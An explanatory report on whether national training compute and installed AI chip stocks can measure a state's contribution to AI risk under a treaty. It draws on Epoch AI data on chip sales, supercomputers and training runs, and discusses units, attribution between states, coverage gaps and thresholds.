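# National training compute and installed AI chips as measures of a state's contribution to AI risk

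## What is counted, and why compute might stand for risk

National training compute and the national stock of AI chips are two candidate measures of how much a state adds to the world's risk from artificial intelligence. In AI, "compute" means both calculation and the machines that perform it. Training compute is the calculation used to make a model, and the chip stock is the hardware on which developers make and run models. Diplomats would need such a measure for a treaty that imposed unequal duties, such as heavier inspections or a lower ceiling on development for the states that add most to the danger. A climate treaty can start from tonnes of carbon dioxide, but no instrument can measure the danger of an AI system directly, so an AI treaty would have to count something else as a proxy.

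Compute is the usual proposal for measuring a state's contribution to AI risk, largely for practical reasons. Chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, install in a building and supply with power, and an outsider can hope to follow some of those steps. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes them as the most important physical input to AI, made almost entirely by one company in Taiwan. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that maintains open databases on chips, data centres and models.) Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable.

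### Work and speed

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. In a training run, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers against a large body of data until the model performs well. The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute. Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A frontier training run is one that is among the largest carried out by its date. Training compute excludes inference, the further computation a trained model uses to produce each answer.

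Unlike FLOP, which is a number of operations, FLOP/s is the number of operations per second that a chip or data centre can perform. A state's installed stock is all the AI chips delivered and in place there at a given date, measured by their combined speed in FLOP/s.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. Epoch AI's database of chip sales uses H100-equivalents, or H100e, based on the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. The term "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers the chip calculates with. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second.

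United States export controls use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which corresponds to about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or twice as many at 8 bits. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so TPP stays about the same. Epoch AI notes that in most cases the choice between the two units makes no difference. Dividing a state's total TPP by 15,800 gives its approximate H100e.

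Both units are flawed because they rely on the peak speed in a specification sheet. A chip running a model also has to fetch data from memory and exchange results with neighbouring chips, and newer chips have improved at these tasks much more than their peak speed suggests. Li reports the size of the discrepancy for Epoch AI in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and the Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch's researchers modelled how many requests each type of chip could serve at once when a model works as an agent, with a long text already in memory and a short addition at each step. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the estimated inference capacity of all chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell generation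 accounted for half of the peak speed and about 73% of the inference capacity.

A state with newer chips could run far more copies of a model than a state with the same number of H100e in older chips, which would matter a good deal for a treaty that assigned duties by share. But the inference index is not a safe replacement. When Epoch's researchers tested it on the Chinese model Kimi K3, an actual Blackwell system delivered about half of what the index had predicted.

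### From a stock of chips to a training run

One multiplication connects the two measures:

total work (FLOP) = peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (s)

Utilisation is the part of the peak speed that the chips actually deliver during the run. They spend the rest of the time waiting for data or for one another. As an example, take 100,000 H100e, the size that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre, in September 2024. Assume 16-bit operations, a utilisation of 40% and a run of 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Then

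100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP,

or roughly three fifths of the work that went into Grok 4. The 40% and the 90 days are assumptions, and the answer moves in proportion to each of them. A stock figure therefore gives a ceiling on what a state's developers could train in a given time. They will usually stay far below it, because the chips stand in many buildings, belong to many firms and have other things to do.

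On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100e for three months, and a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an article of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. A state with 0.2% of the operating chips could therefore carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months if it used all of them for that run. A threshold count, which counts a state only for runs or data centres above a set size, would include that state, while a share count, which gives each state its percentage of the world total, would treat its contribution as negligible.

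Epoch's figure for the end of 2025 is already old. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during that year. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total kept growing at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Epoch measured up to mid-2026, it would have passed 30 million H100e by the middle of that year, though this is an extrapolation and Epoch's own next total may differ. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A state that kept all its chips but bought no more between mid-2025 and mid-2026 would have lost about three fifths of its share of the world total.

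These counts are also inexact, and most of Epoch's intervals span a factor of about two. The database covers five large chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), counts chips on delivery even if the building that will house them isn't ready, and does not subtract chips that have gone out of service. Epoch expects the retired chips to matter little because growth is so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock.

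Any such figure for a state raises four questions: whether it tracks danger, whose compute it counts, how much it misses, and who can check it.

### Does the figure track danger?

Training compute might stand for risk because it is a proxy for what a model can do, and hence for the harm it could cause. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) present this as the reasoning behind compute thresholds in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. A compute threshold is a legal line at some number of FLOP, above which extra duties apply to a model. They describe such thresholds as simple and clean, but also imprecise.

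The link from compute to capability rests on scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's prediction errors shrink at a steady, predictable rate as developers increase compute along with data and model size. Proposals for national shares tend to overlook that each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar further improvement, so ten times the compute does not make a model ten times as capable. In *United States vs China*, Heffernan (2026) reports a rough estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute would by itself give a lead of about thirteen months. The figure is second-hand and deserves caution. If it is even roughly right, a treaty that assigned duties in strict proportion to compute would treat a state with a lead of about a year as sixteen times as dangerous as its rival.

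Three things weaken the link further. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained per FLOP, rises over time, so the same ability needs less compute each year. Developers can also distil a stronger model by training a new one on its outputs, which gives the new model part of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. In the analysis that Heffernan reports, distillation by Chinese developers recovers about half of the thirteen months. Finally, developers can fine-tune an existing model, or train it further for a particular purpose, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

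Training compute can also understate a model's capabilities, because a model can do more when it uses more compute at inference, by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that this might make a model trained below a legal threshold as powerful as models above it. The paper also notes that gains from extra inference eventually flatten out, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. It considers counting inference compute towards the threshold, but finds that the result would then depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself.

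This objection applies only to training compute. The installed stock includes chips that run models as well as chips that train them, so the more that capability comes from inference, the better the stock looks as a measure and the worse training compute looks. Neither measure captures copying well, though. A state whose firms download a strong model published by someone else acquires its abilities with no training compute of its own, and needs only enough chips to run it.

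The link from capability to harm is weaker still. Two developers can train models with the same number of FLOP but pose different risks if one tests its model for dangerous skills, blocks requests for help with weapons and guards the model's files against theft, while the other publishes everything on the first day. Compute figures also don't reflect intent, since a thousand chips add the same amount to a national total in a weapons laboratory as in a hospital. Nor do they distinguish between types of model. A specialised model of biological sequences may need far less compute than a general chatbot and still be more useful to someone who wants to design a pathogen.

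Defenders of compute as a measure can reply that a treaty has to be based on what states could do. Arms-control agreements limit missiles and launchers, whatever governments intend to do with them, because inspectors can count them. The reply has force, but it makes compute a measure of potential rather than risk, and two states with equal potential may present very unequal risks. A treaty that relied on compute alone would also give states no credit for safeguards, and therefore no incentive to improve them.

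### What the advocates and the sceptics have argued

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the main statement of the case for compute. Its nineteen authors come from OpenAI, several universities and AI policy research institutes. The paper names four properties that make compute useful to governments seeking to govern AI. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need large installations that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell chips to a buyer, whereas it is hardly possible to withhold an algorithm once it is public. It is also quantifiable, and a small number of suppliers dominate its supply chain.

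Only detectability and quantifiability concern measurement. Excludability and a concentrated supply chain concern what a government can do about compute once it has decided to act. The case is therefore largely that compute gives governments leverage, which it could do very well even if it were only a mediocre measure of danger.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk "is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes both judgements, agrees that thresholds erode, and adds distillation and cheap fine-tuning as ways round them.

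Defenders of compute thresholds have conceded much of this and narrowed their claim. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe the thresholds as one tool among many, insufficient on their own. They argue that regulators need not choose between compute and capability thresholds, because capability thresholds can supplement compute thresholds. They also want more work on "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for gains in algorithmic efficiency, and on combining compute with capability tests or a model's number of users. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) repeats the argument that compute is a good initial filter, then projects how many models will exceed fixed thresholds as the industry grows. Its median projection for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act and 81 above the 10^26 FLOP threshold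 in the American AI Diffusion Framework.

The case for using compute as a filter seems sound for rules that apply to companies. A filter can be crude if somebody looks more closely at whatever it catches. But a treaty with unequal duties may use the compute figure itself to set each state's duty, with no closer look. The figure would then have to be right about the proportions between states, as well as about which states are above the threshold. Hardly anything in the case for a filter supports this stronger use. The difficulty would be smaller if a high figure only led to an inspection.

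### Whose compute is it?

A chip can be linked to as many as three states: the host state, where it is located; the owner state, where its owner is headquartered; and the user state, whose firms run work on it. These are the same state when a university uses its own computer on campus, but they often differ in the AI industry because developers rent chips. Remote access, the use of chips in another place over a network, usually means renting them from a cloud provider, and the customer may be in a different country from the chips.

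Even leading developers normally rent their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that cloud partners own virtually all the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic. Owners, in turn, don't always use their own compute to develop AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, a large portion of Google's compute is unavailable to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it elsewhere. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Anthropic is listed as its user in Epoch's table of record data centres. Both companies are American, so the compute is credited to the same country whether it is counted by owner or by user, but the two counts would differ if the firms were in different countries.

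Chips can be assigned to a state by location, ownership or use, and each method is relevant to a different concern. The host state can send inspectors and cut the power. The owner state can order its company to end a contract. The user state's firms gain the capability, so use is the most relevant of the three if danger comes from what developers build, but it is also the hardest to establish. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which maps large AI systems by location, warns that location does not determine who uses them, since many are open to remote customers. For this reason, even a careful count can miss computing power that a country's firms use abroad. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China, for example, covers chips that physically entered the country and excludes foreign cloud compute that Chinese customers rent, mostly legally.

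Two of Epoch AI's figures are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022. Epoch AI also reports that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The first figure includes chips in the United States regardless of who owns them, and the second includes chips the five companies keep abroad, so neither confirms the other.

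### How much is missing, and who can check?

Coverage, the part of the real total that a dataset contains, varies with the method and the country. The chip-sales database starts from the sellers and aims to cover most of the world total. Epoch's database of data centres starts from satellite images and building permits, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it held 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. A gap of that size matters for ranking states mainly because it differs between countries. Staff of the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque, and they left China out of their chart of planned construction. A treaty that used the published numbers without correction would favour states whose compute is hard to observe.

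The source of the data also determines who can verify each measure. Figures on chip sales come from company accounts, analysts and the press, so a foreign government has to trust those sources or obtain its own figures. A state with satellites can observe buildings, cooling plant and power lines without anyone's consent, but it cannot observe training compute this way. An observer may know the size of a data centre to within a factor of two and still be unable to tell whether its chips were used over a summer for one frontier run, a hundred small experiments or serving customers, because the operator holds the records of utilisation and run length. Satellite images do not show rental contracts either.

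Both measures would probably be less accurate under a treaty than today's error ranges suggest. Companies have so far published figures on chips and models when no treaty obligations depended on them. If higher figures meant heavier obligations, governments and firms would have a motive to underreport, to split a large training run into several smaller ones, or to rent chips abroad instead of installing them at home.

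## Epoch AI's record of training runs by country

Anyone adding up a state's training compute will probably start from Epoch AI's database of AI models, which Epoch AI describes as the largest public database of its kind. According to its documentation, the database lists 3,731 models and gives a country for 98% of them but training compute for only 38%. Epoch's staff copy a model's training compute when the developer has published it and estimate it otherwise, so any national total includes the errors in their estimates.

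### Estimating one run

Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out two main methods. Epoch's staff prefer to count the operations that the training must have taken. A language model consists of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Hence

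training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a text that the model goes through twice counts twice. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so for them only the parameters in use count.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good example because Meta disclosed the inputs: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

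6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

and *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch's table of its largest entries, records that Meta's own paper states the same total.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilisation, as already done for Colossus 1. The same table lists 16,384 H100s for the Llama run, each with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation of large runs. At 40%, the chips would perform about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day, and a 70-day run would come to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, within 4% of the first method's estimate. But the 40% and the 70 days are assumptions, and other plausible values fit less well. An analyst who knew only the number of chips, and allowed for anything from 60 days at 30% utilisation to 100 days at 50%, would get a range of 2.5 to 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

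Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, is a fairer test because Meta published the chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates its training compute both ways. About 1.7 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, at an assumed utilisation of 40%, give 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10^23. The 9% difference is negligible for ranking states. However, developers seldom publish enough for either calculation. The database lists a training time for 15% of its models and the relevant utilisation figure for 2%.

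When both methods fail, Epoch's staff estimate a model's compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each benchmark, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI checked the procedure by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the procedure gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

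That error points to a problem for any treaty. An estimate of this kind measures capability and expresses it in FLOP, so a developer that found a way to train with less compute would appear to have used more than it did. Such estimates are also circular as evidence that compute tracks capability, so Epoch AI tells users to exclude them when studying the relationship between the two.

Epoch grades each entry by its likely error. It has 90% confidence that a "Confident" figure is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but *Compute-intensive models* gives an interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so GPT-4 may have used less than 10^25.

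### Whose run it is

Epoch AI assigns a model to the country of the organisation that developed it, regardless of where the data centre is. On its page counting models by country, Epoch assigns a company with offices in several countries to the one where it has its headquarters, and puts models by organisations from different countries in a separate "Multinational" group. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a count by user state, so a model that a French company trained on rented chips in Norway would count as French.

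Other organisations apply different rules to the same database. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides a multinational model's compute equally among its countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* and the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), count such a model in full for each country. A joint British and American run of 10^26 FLOP would thus add nothing to either country's total under Epoch's rule, 5 × 10^25 FLOP to each under Poleg's, and one whole model to each country's count under the other two.

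Britain's position depends heavily on this choice, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its parent company in California. *Compute-intensive models* labels two of DeepMind's Gemini models as American, British and multinational at once. According to the text on Epoch AI's country page, Britain has 42 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but the table below it yields only about 9. The most likely explanation is that models like Gemini count as British in the text and as multinational in the table.

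### What developers no longer disclose

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is the most recent list of very large training runs with enough detail to sort them by country. It contains 33 models that Epoch's staff believe took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed 19 of them, and none of those 19 has an estimate in the list's "high-precision" class. Eight of the 19, all by OpenAI or Google DeepMind, have no compute figure. Epoch's staff included OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for instance, because OpenAI had the hardware for a run of that size and had probably built o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

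Disclosure has not recovered since. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* also found no indication of which chips developers had used for at least 40% of the leading models it examined. American models still appear to use the most compute, but Stanford HAI cautions that the comparison with China in recent years "cannot be fully substantiated" because the American developers have not reported their figures.

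The gap therefore affects mainly the state with the largest total. For chips, Chinese installations are the harder ones to observe. But the Chinese training figures are less certain than their classification implies. The list classes two Chinese models, ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Zhipu AI's GLM-4, as high-precision, while the underlying entries in *Compute-intensive models* are graded "Speculative" and "Likely". Doubao-pro's parameter count comes from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese site for investors, and its number of tokens is inferred from a reported volume of data. Zhipu disclosed that GLM-4 was trained on ten trillion tokens but not the model's size, so the entry uses someone else's guess of 200 billion parameters. With 160 billion parameters, GLM-4's training compute would fall below 10^25 FLOP.

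A rival government could check only part of this. If a developer publishes a model's files, anyone can count the parameters, but they have to take the developer's word for the number of training tokens. If the developer keeps the files private, they have to take its word for both numbers.

The record may already be missing the largest training runs. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, although it estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, someone should have trained a model with considerably more compute by then. Perhaps growth has slowed, or developers have used their extra compute for other purposes. It seems at least as likely that larger runs took place and their developers published too little for Epoch AI to estimate the compute used.

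### Counting runs or adding up FLOP

With these cautions, the mid-2025 list is good enough to compare counting each country's runs above a threshold with measuring its share of total FLOP. The table credits Google DeepMind's six models to the United States, where its parent company is based. The shares cover the 25 runs for which Epoch gives a compute figure, which total about 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP.

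| State | Runs above 10^25 FLOP | Runs above 10^26 FLOP | Share of summed FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 (1st) | 2 (1st) | 90% (1st) |
| China | 4 (2nd) | none | 7% (2nd) |
| France | 2 (3rd) | none | 3% (3rd) |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 (4th) | none | 1% (4th) |

The states that appear rank in the same order on each measure, but the gaps between them vary. The United States has six and a half times as many runs above 10^25 FLOP as China, and about thirteen times the compute. The only two runs listed at 10^26 FLOP or more are both American, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4's place is doubtful because Epoch estimates its training compute at between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came too late for the list and would be a third American entry.

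Lowering the threshold also changes the order of the countries. Epoch AI's country page has cumulative counts of models above 10^23 FLOP up to September 2025. The table stacks the countries' counts, so each country's own number is the difference between two lines. On that reading, China had 169 such models, the United States 151, other single countries 61 and Britain 9, with 63 more in the multinational group. (The text above the table puts the United States at over half and China at a quarter, which does not match and may be older.) China's lead is small and might disappear if the multinational models were divided among countries. Still, a treaty that counted runs above 10^23 FLOP would treat China and the United States as roughly equal, while one with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would place duties on the United States alone.

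A smaller producer of notable models can be absent from the list of runs above 10^25 FLOP. South Korea has no model on the list, although it developed five of the notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, behind 50 for the United States and 30 for China.

A threshold can leave out a large amount of compute. About 420 of the 453 models on the country page lie below 10^25 FLOP, and Chinese developers trained about 165 of these. Suppose, for illustration, that each took 10^24 FLOP, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The Chinese models would then add up to almost twice the compute of China's four largest runs, and China's share of the world total would rise from 7% to about 15%. Whether that should matter depends on the treaty's purpose. A hundred medium-sized runs add little to the danger if it lies in the most capable model a state has, but they may add a good deal if it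 lies in the number of teams that know how to train such models.

A state's share of training compute includes the medium runs but does not show how the compute was distributed among its runs. One run of 10^26 FLOP and a hundred runs of 10^24 give the same share. If a small state's only developer carried out a single run of 10^26, the state's share of the compute in the table would be about 7%. That is close to China's share, although the run would have used nearly three times the compute of the largest Chinese run on the list. If the world total were ten times as large, the same run would make up less than 1% of it.

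Poor data also affect the two counts differently. The threshold count only requires knowing whether a run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so it includes the eight American models without a compute figure, whereas the share counts them as zero. But the threshold count is very sensitive to small errors near the line. Saudi Arabia is in the table because of one model, Aramco's Metabrain, with an imprecise estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and an estimate 10% lower would remove the country. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they are above it.

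A large error in the estimate for one model can change a country's share substantially, though small errors near a threshold have little effect. Grok-3 accounts for 37% of all the compute in the table, and Epoch grades its estimate "Confident", which allows for an error of a factor of 3. China's share, currently 7%, would be 9% if the true figure for Grok-3 were a third of the estimate, and 4% if it were three times the estimate. China's duties under a treaty could thus differ by a factor of about two because of uncertainty about a single American model, even if nothing changed in China. Adding Grok 4 to the list would similarly lower China's share to about 5%.

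For Google DeepMind, the choice of country matters more than either kind of error. If its models were counted as British, Britain would have six runs above 10^25 FLOP, putting it second, ahead of China. Britain would rank third by share of training compute, with about 5%, partly because four of the six runs have no compute figure.

Poleg gives more recent compute totals than the list, summing the estimates in Epoch's database of notable models by year of publication, with data to August 2026. Poleg concludes that the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute, which agrees with their combined 97% share in the table. The split between the two countries is less reliable. Epoch AI points out that Chinese models have historically been less likely to qualify as notable, so a sum over notable models probably understates China's share. Poleg's sum also omits models without a compute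 estimate, which understates the US share.

### Growth above a fixed line

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold rises quickly. Epoch AI's country page shows a cumulative total of 13 models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2021, 44 at the end of 2022, 163 at the end of 2023, 329 at the end of 2024 and 453 by September 2025. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the earliest model on the list of runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the list had 33 models a little over two years later. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first known model above 10^26 FLOP.

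Past totals keep rising too, as Epoch's staff find models they had missed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. The country page, which includes entries Epoch added later, shows about 420 for the same date. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the most prominent releases usually enter the database within days, while less prominent ones may take months. Any assessment would therefore understate the total for a state whose developers attract little attention, and that total would rise afterwards.

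In the same May 2025 study, Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed each compute threshold. It extrapolates investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models per year and the number of models near the frontier, then draws simulated models from the historical distribution of compute. In the median case, about 30 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, so the number roughly doubles every year. The conservative case has about 10 and 61 models by those dates, and the aggressive case has about 80 and 528. Epoch AI does not separately count variants that developers make by further training an existing model, so the count under a treaty that included each variant would reach these numbers sooner.

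A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that singled out one state in 2025 will therefore cover more states later, including some that are no closer to the frontier than before. One remedy is to tie the threshold to the largest run. In its median case, Epoch projects that only 11 models will exceed a tenth of the largest model's compute in 2030. The largest run on the mid-2025 list is Grok-3, and a tenth of its compute is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six of the runs with a compute figure exceed that level, all of them by American companies or Google DeepMind.

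A threshold that rose with the leaders would keep the number of registered runs manageable. But a state that stayed a constant distance behind them would never have to register a run, even after its models had passed the level of compute that first worried the negotiators. Under a fixed threshold, that state would eventually have to register its runs, as would many others, and the treaty's inspectors would have to decide which of several hundred models were worth examining.

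## Epoch AI's two counts of installed chips

A count of installed chips does not depend on what developers disclose about their models, so it avoids the largest gap in the record of training runs. Epoch AI maintains two counts. For the first, researchers searched for individual installations and added up the computing speed of those they found. For the second, Epoch's staff started from chipmakers' sales and traced the chips to their owners and the countries where they ended up. In both, the United States or its companies have roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing power. Estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%.

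### A list of AI supercomputers

Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim compiled the list of installations and published it in April 2025 with *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The main public ranking until then, the Top500, was of little use for AI. Owners enter it voluntarily, cloud companies have little reason to do so, and Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022. The Top500 also ranks machines by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than AI work requires. Japan's Fugaku and Microsoft's Eagle have similar 64-bit scores, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic because it contains chips suited to AI.

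Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus that can support the training of large models and that had at least 1% of the speed of the leading system when it started up. The threshold therefore rises as the leading system gets faster. In 2019 it was about 35 H100e. By March 2025, the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, and the threshold was about 2,000 H100e, so a state that built twenty sites of 1,500 H100e that spring would have added nothing to its total.

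To find systems, the researchers used a program that ran Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" over consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. They added searches by country and year. The searches returned more than 20,000 websites. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted the names and chip counts of any systems mentioned, and removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates. The researchers then checked the candidates by hand and looked up each one's chips, owner, location and starting date. They also took systems from the Top500, where they could often infer the number of AI chips by dividing the reported processor cores by the cores per chip.

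The dataset grew to 825 entries, but the analysis uses 470 of them. Pilz and colleagues left out 113 systems that were still at the planning stage, 99 that mostly fell below the size limit, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single installations and 15 whose existence or details were too doubtful. Leaving out the planned systems matters a good deal when ranking states, because a state can announce far more than it has built.

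Two analysts who read Chinese searched for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong, and an Epoch employee gave most of the Chinese entries an extra check. Pilz and colleagues withheld the search method and anything that would identify the Chinese systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had later become inaccessible through redactions or malware. Researchers can write to them for the method. The precaution is understandable, but it means readers can't check the Chinese total system by system, as they can the American one. A Chinese delegation would know which systems were missing and would have no reason to point them out.

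### 15% or 10%, from the same list

As of March 2025, the systems on the list came to 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. In 16-bit operations per second, the same systems came to 9.1 × 10^20, 1.9 × 10^20 and 5.6 × 10^19. Pilz and colleagues put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%, and these are shares of 16-bit speed. On that measure the American total is about five times the Chinese one. In H100e it is nearly eight times. (The paper itself gives "almost 9 times", which fits neither pair of totals.)

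The difference comes from the conversion to H100e, for which the researchers divided each chip's speed in the shortest number format it supports by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that cannot calculate with 8-bit numbers therefore counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison, and Chinese installations probably contain more of these chips. Allowing for the few systems in other countries, the shares in H100e would be roughly 80% for the United States and 10% for China.

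Total processing performance, the unit used in export controls, counts such a chip in full. A treaty that used that unit would put China's share nearer 15%, so the choice of unit changes China's share by a third.

### What a sample of 10–20% can show

The list's compilers estimate that it contains only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, based on comparing their totals with chip production and the largest companies' chip stocks. Coverage is better for the biggest training runs, with about half of the systems used for them included. The list has about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's.

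A small sample still gives correct shares if it catches the same fraction of every country's capacity. If it does not, then

true capacity = recorded capacity / coverage

has to be worked out for each country separately. Suppose the list held 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's. The true shares would be about 63% for the United States and 25% for China. With the American and Chinese coverage swapped, they would be 84% and 8%. Overall coverage stays between 10% and 20% in both cases, so the same list is compatible with either result.

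Excluding a single large system, Colossus, would also lower the American share of 16-bit speed from 75% to about 70% and raise China's by about three points.

Coverage almost certainly differs between countries. Pilz and colleagues expect that they found government systems much more reliably than company ones, because governments publicise their machines. This should inflate the shares of states that rely on public supercomputers and depress the American share, since private companies own most of the large American systems. Chinese secrecy has the opposite effect on the American share, but nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out.

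Pilz and colleagues still trust the country shares, mainly because they could check them against other data. They decline to compare individual companies or types of chip on the same list because they think uneven coverage would distort those comparisons more. They also maintain that growing secrecy among Chinese owners has not reduced their coverage. A large American lead is consistent with the rest of the industry. Three American firms had 68% of the cloud market in 2019, and as of early 2025 American companies had trained 18 of the 25 largest models on record.

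This is good support for the ranking but much weaker support for a Chinese share of 15% rather than 10% or 20%. Cloud revenue and model counts are also poor evidence of where machines are located. China's share in the list rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%, and the compilers are unsure whether the rise was real or the result of sparse data. A treaty based on the list and signed in early 2022 might have assigned China about 40% of the world's AI capacity.

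### From revenue to chips

Sales data largely solve the coverage problem, because a handful of companies sell nearly all the leading chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* presented estimates based on sales data in January 2026. The world total was above 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

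Nvidia, the largest seller, publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely the number of chips it has sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data therefore relies on a division for each type of chip:

chips sold = revenue from that chip / average price.

Epoch's model can be tested on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed a total. Epoch's staff attribute about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper chips sold outside China up to October 2025. That makes 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Huang's figures were 4 million chips and $100 billion. For Blackwell, the next generation, the model yields about 2.5 million chips, while Huang's statement implies 3 million. Errors of this size are small compared with the differences between states.

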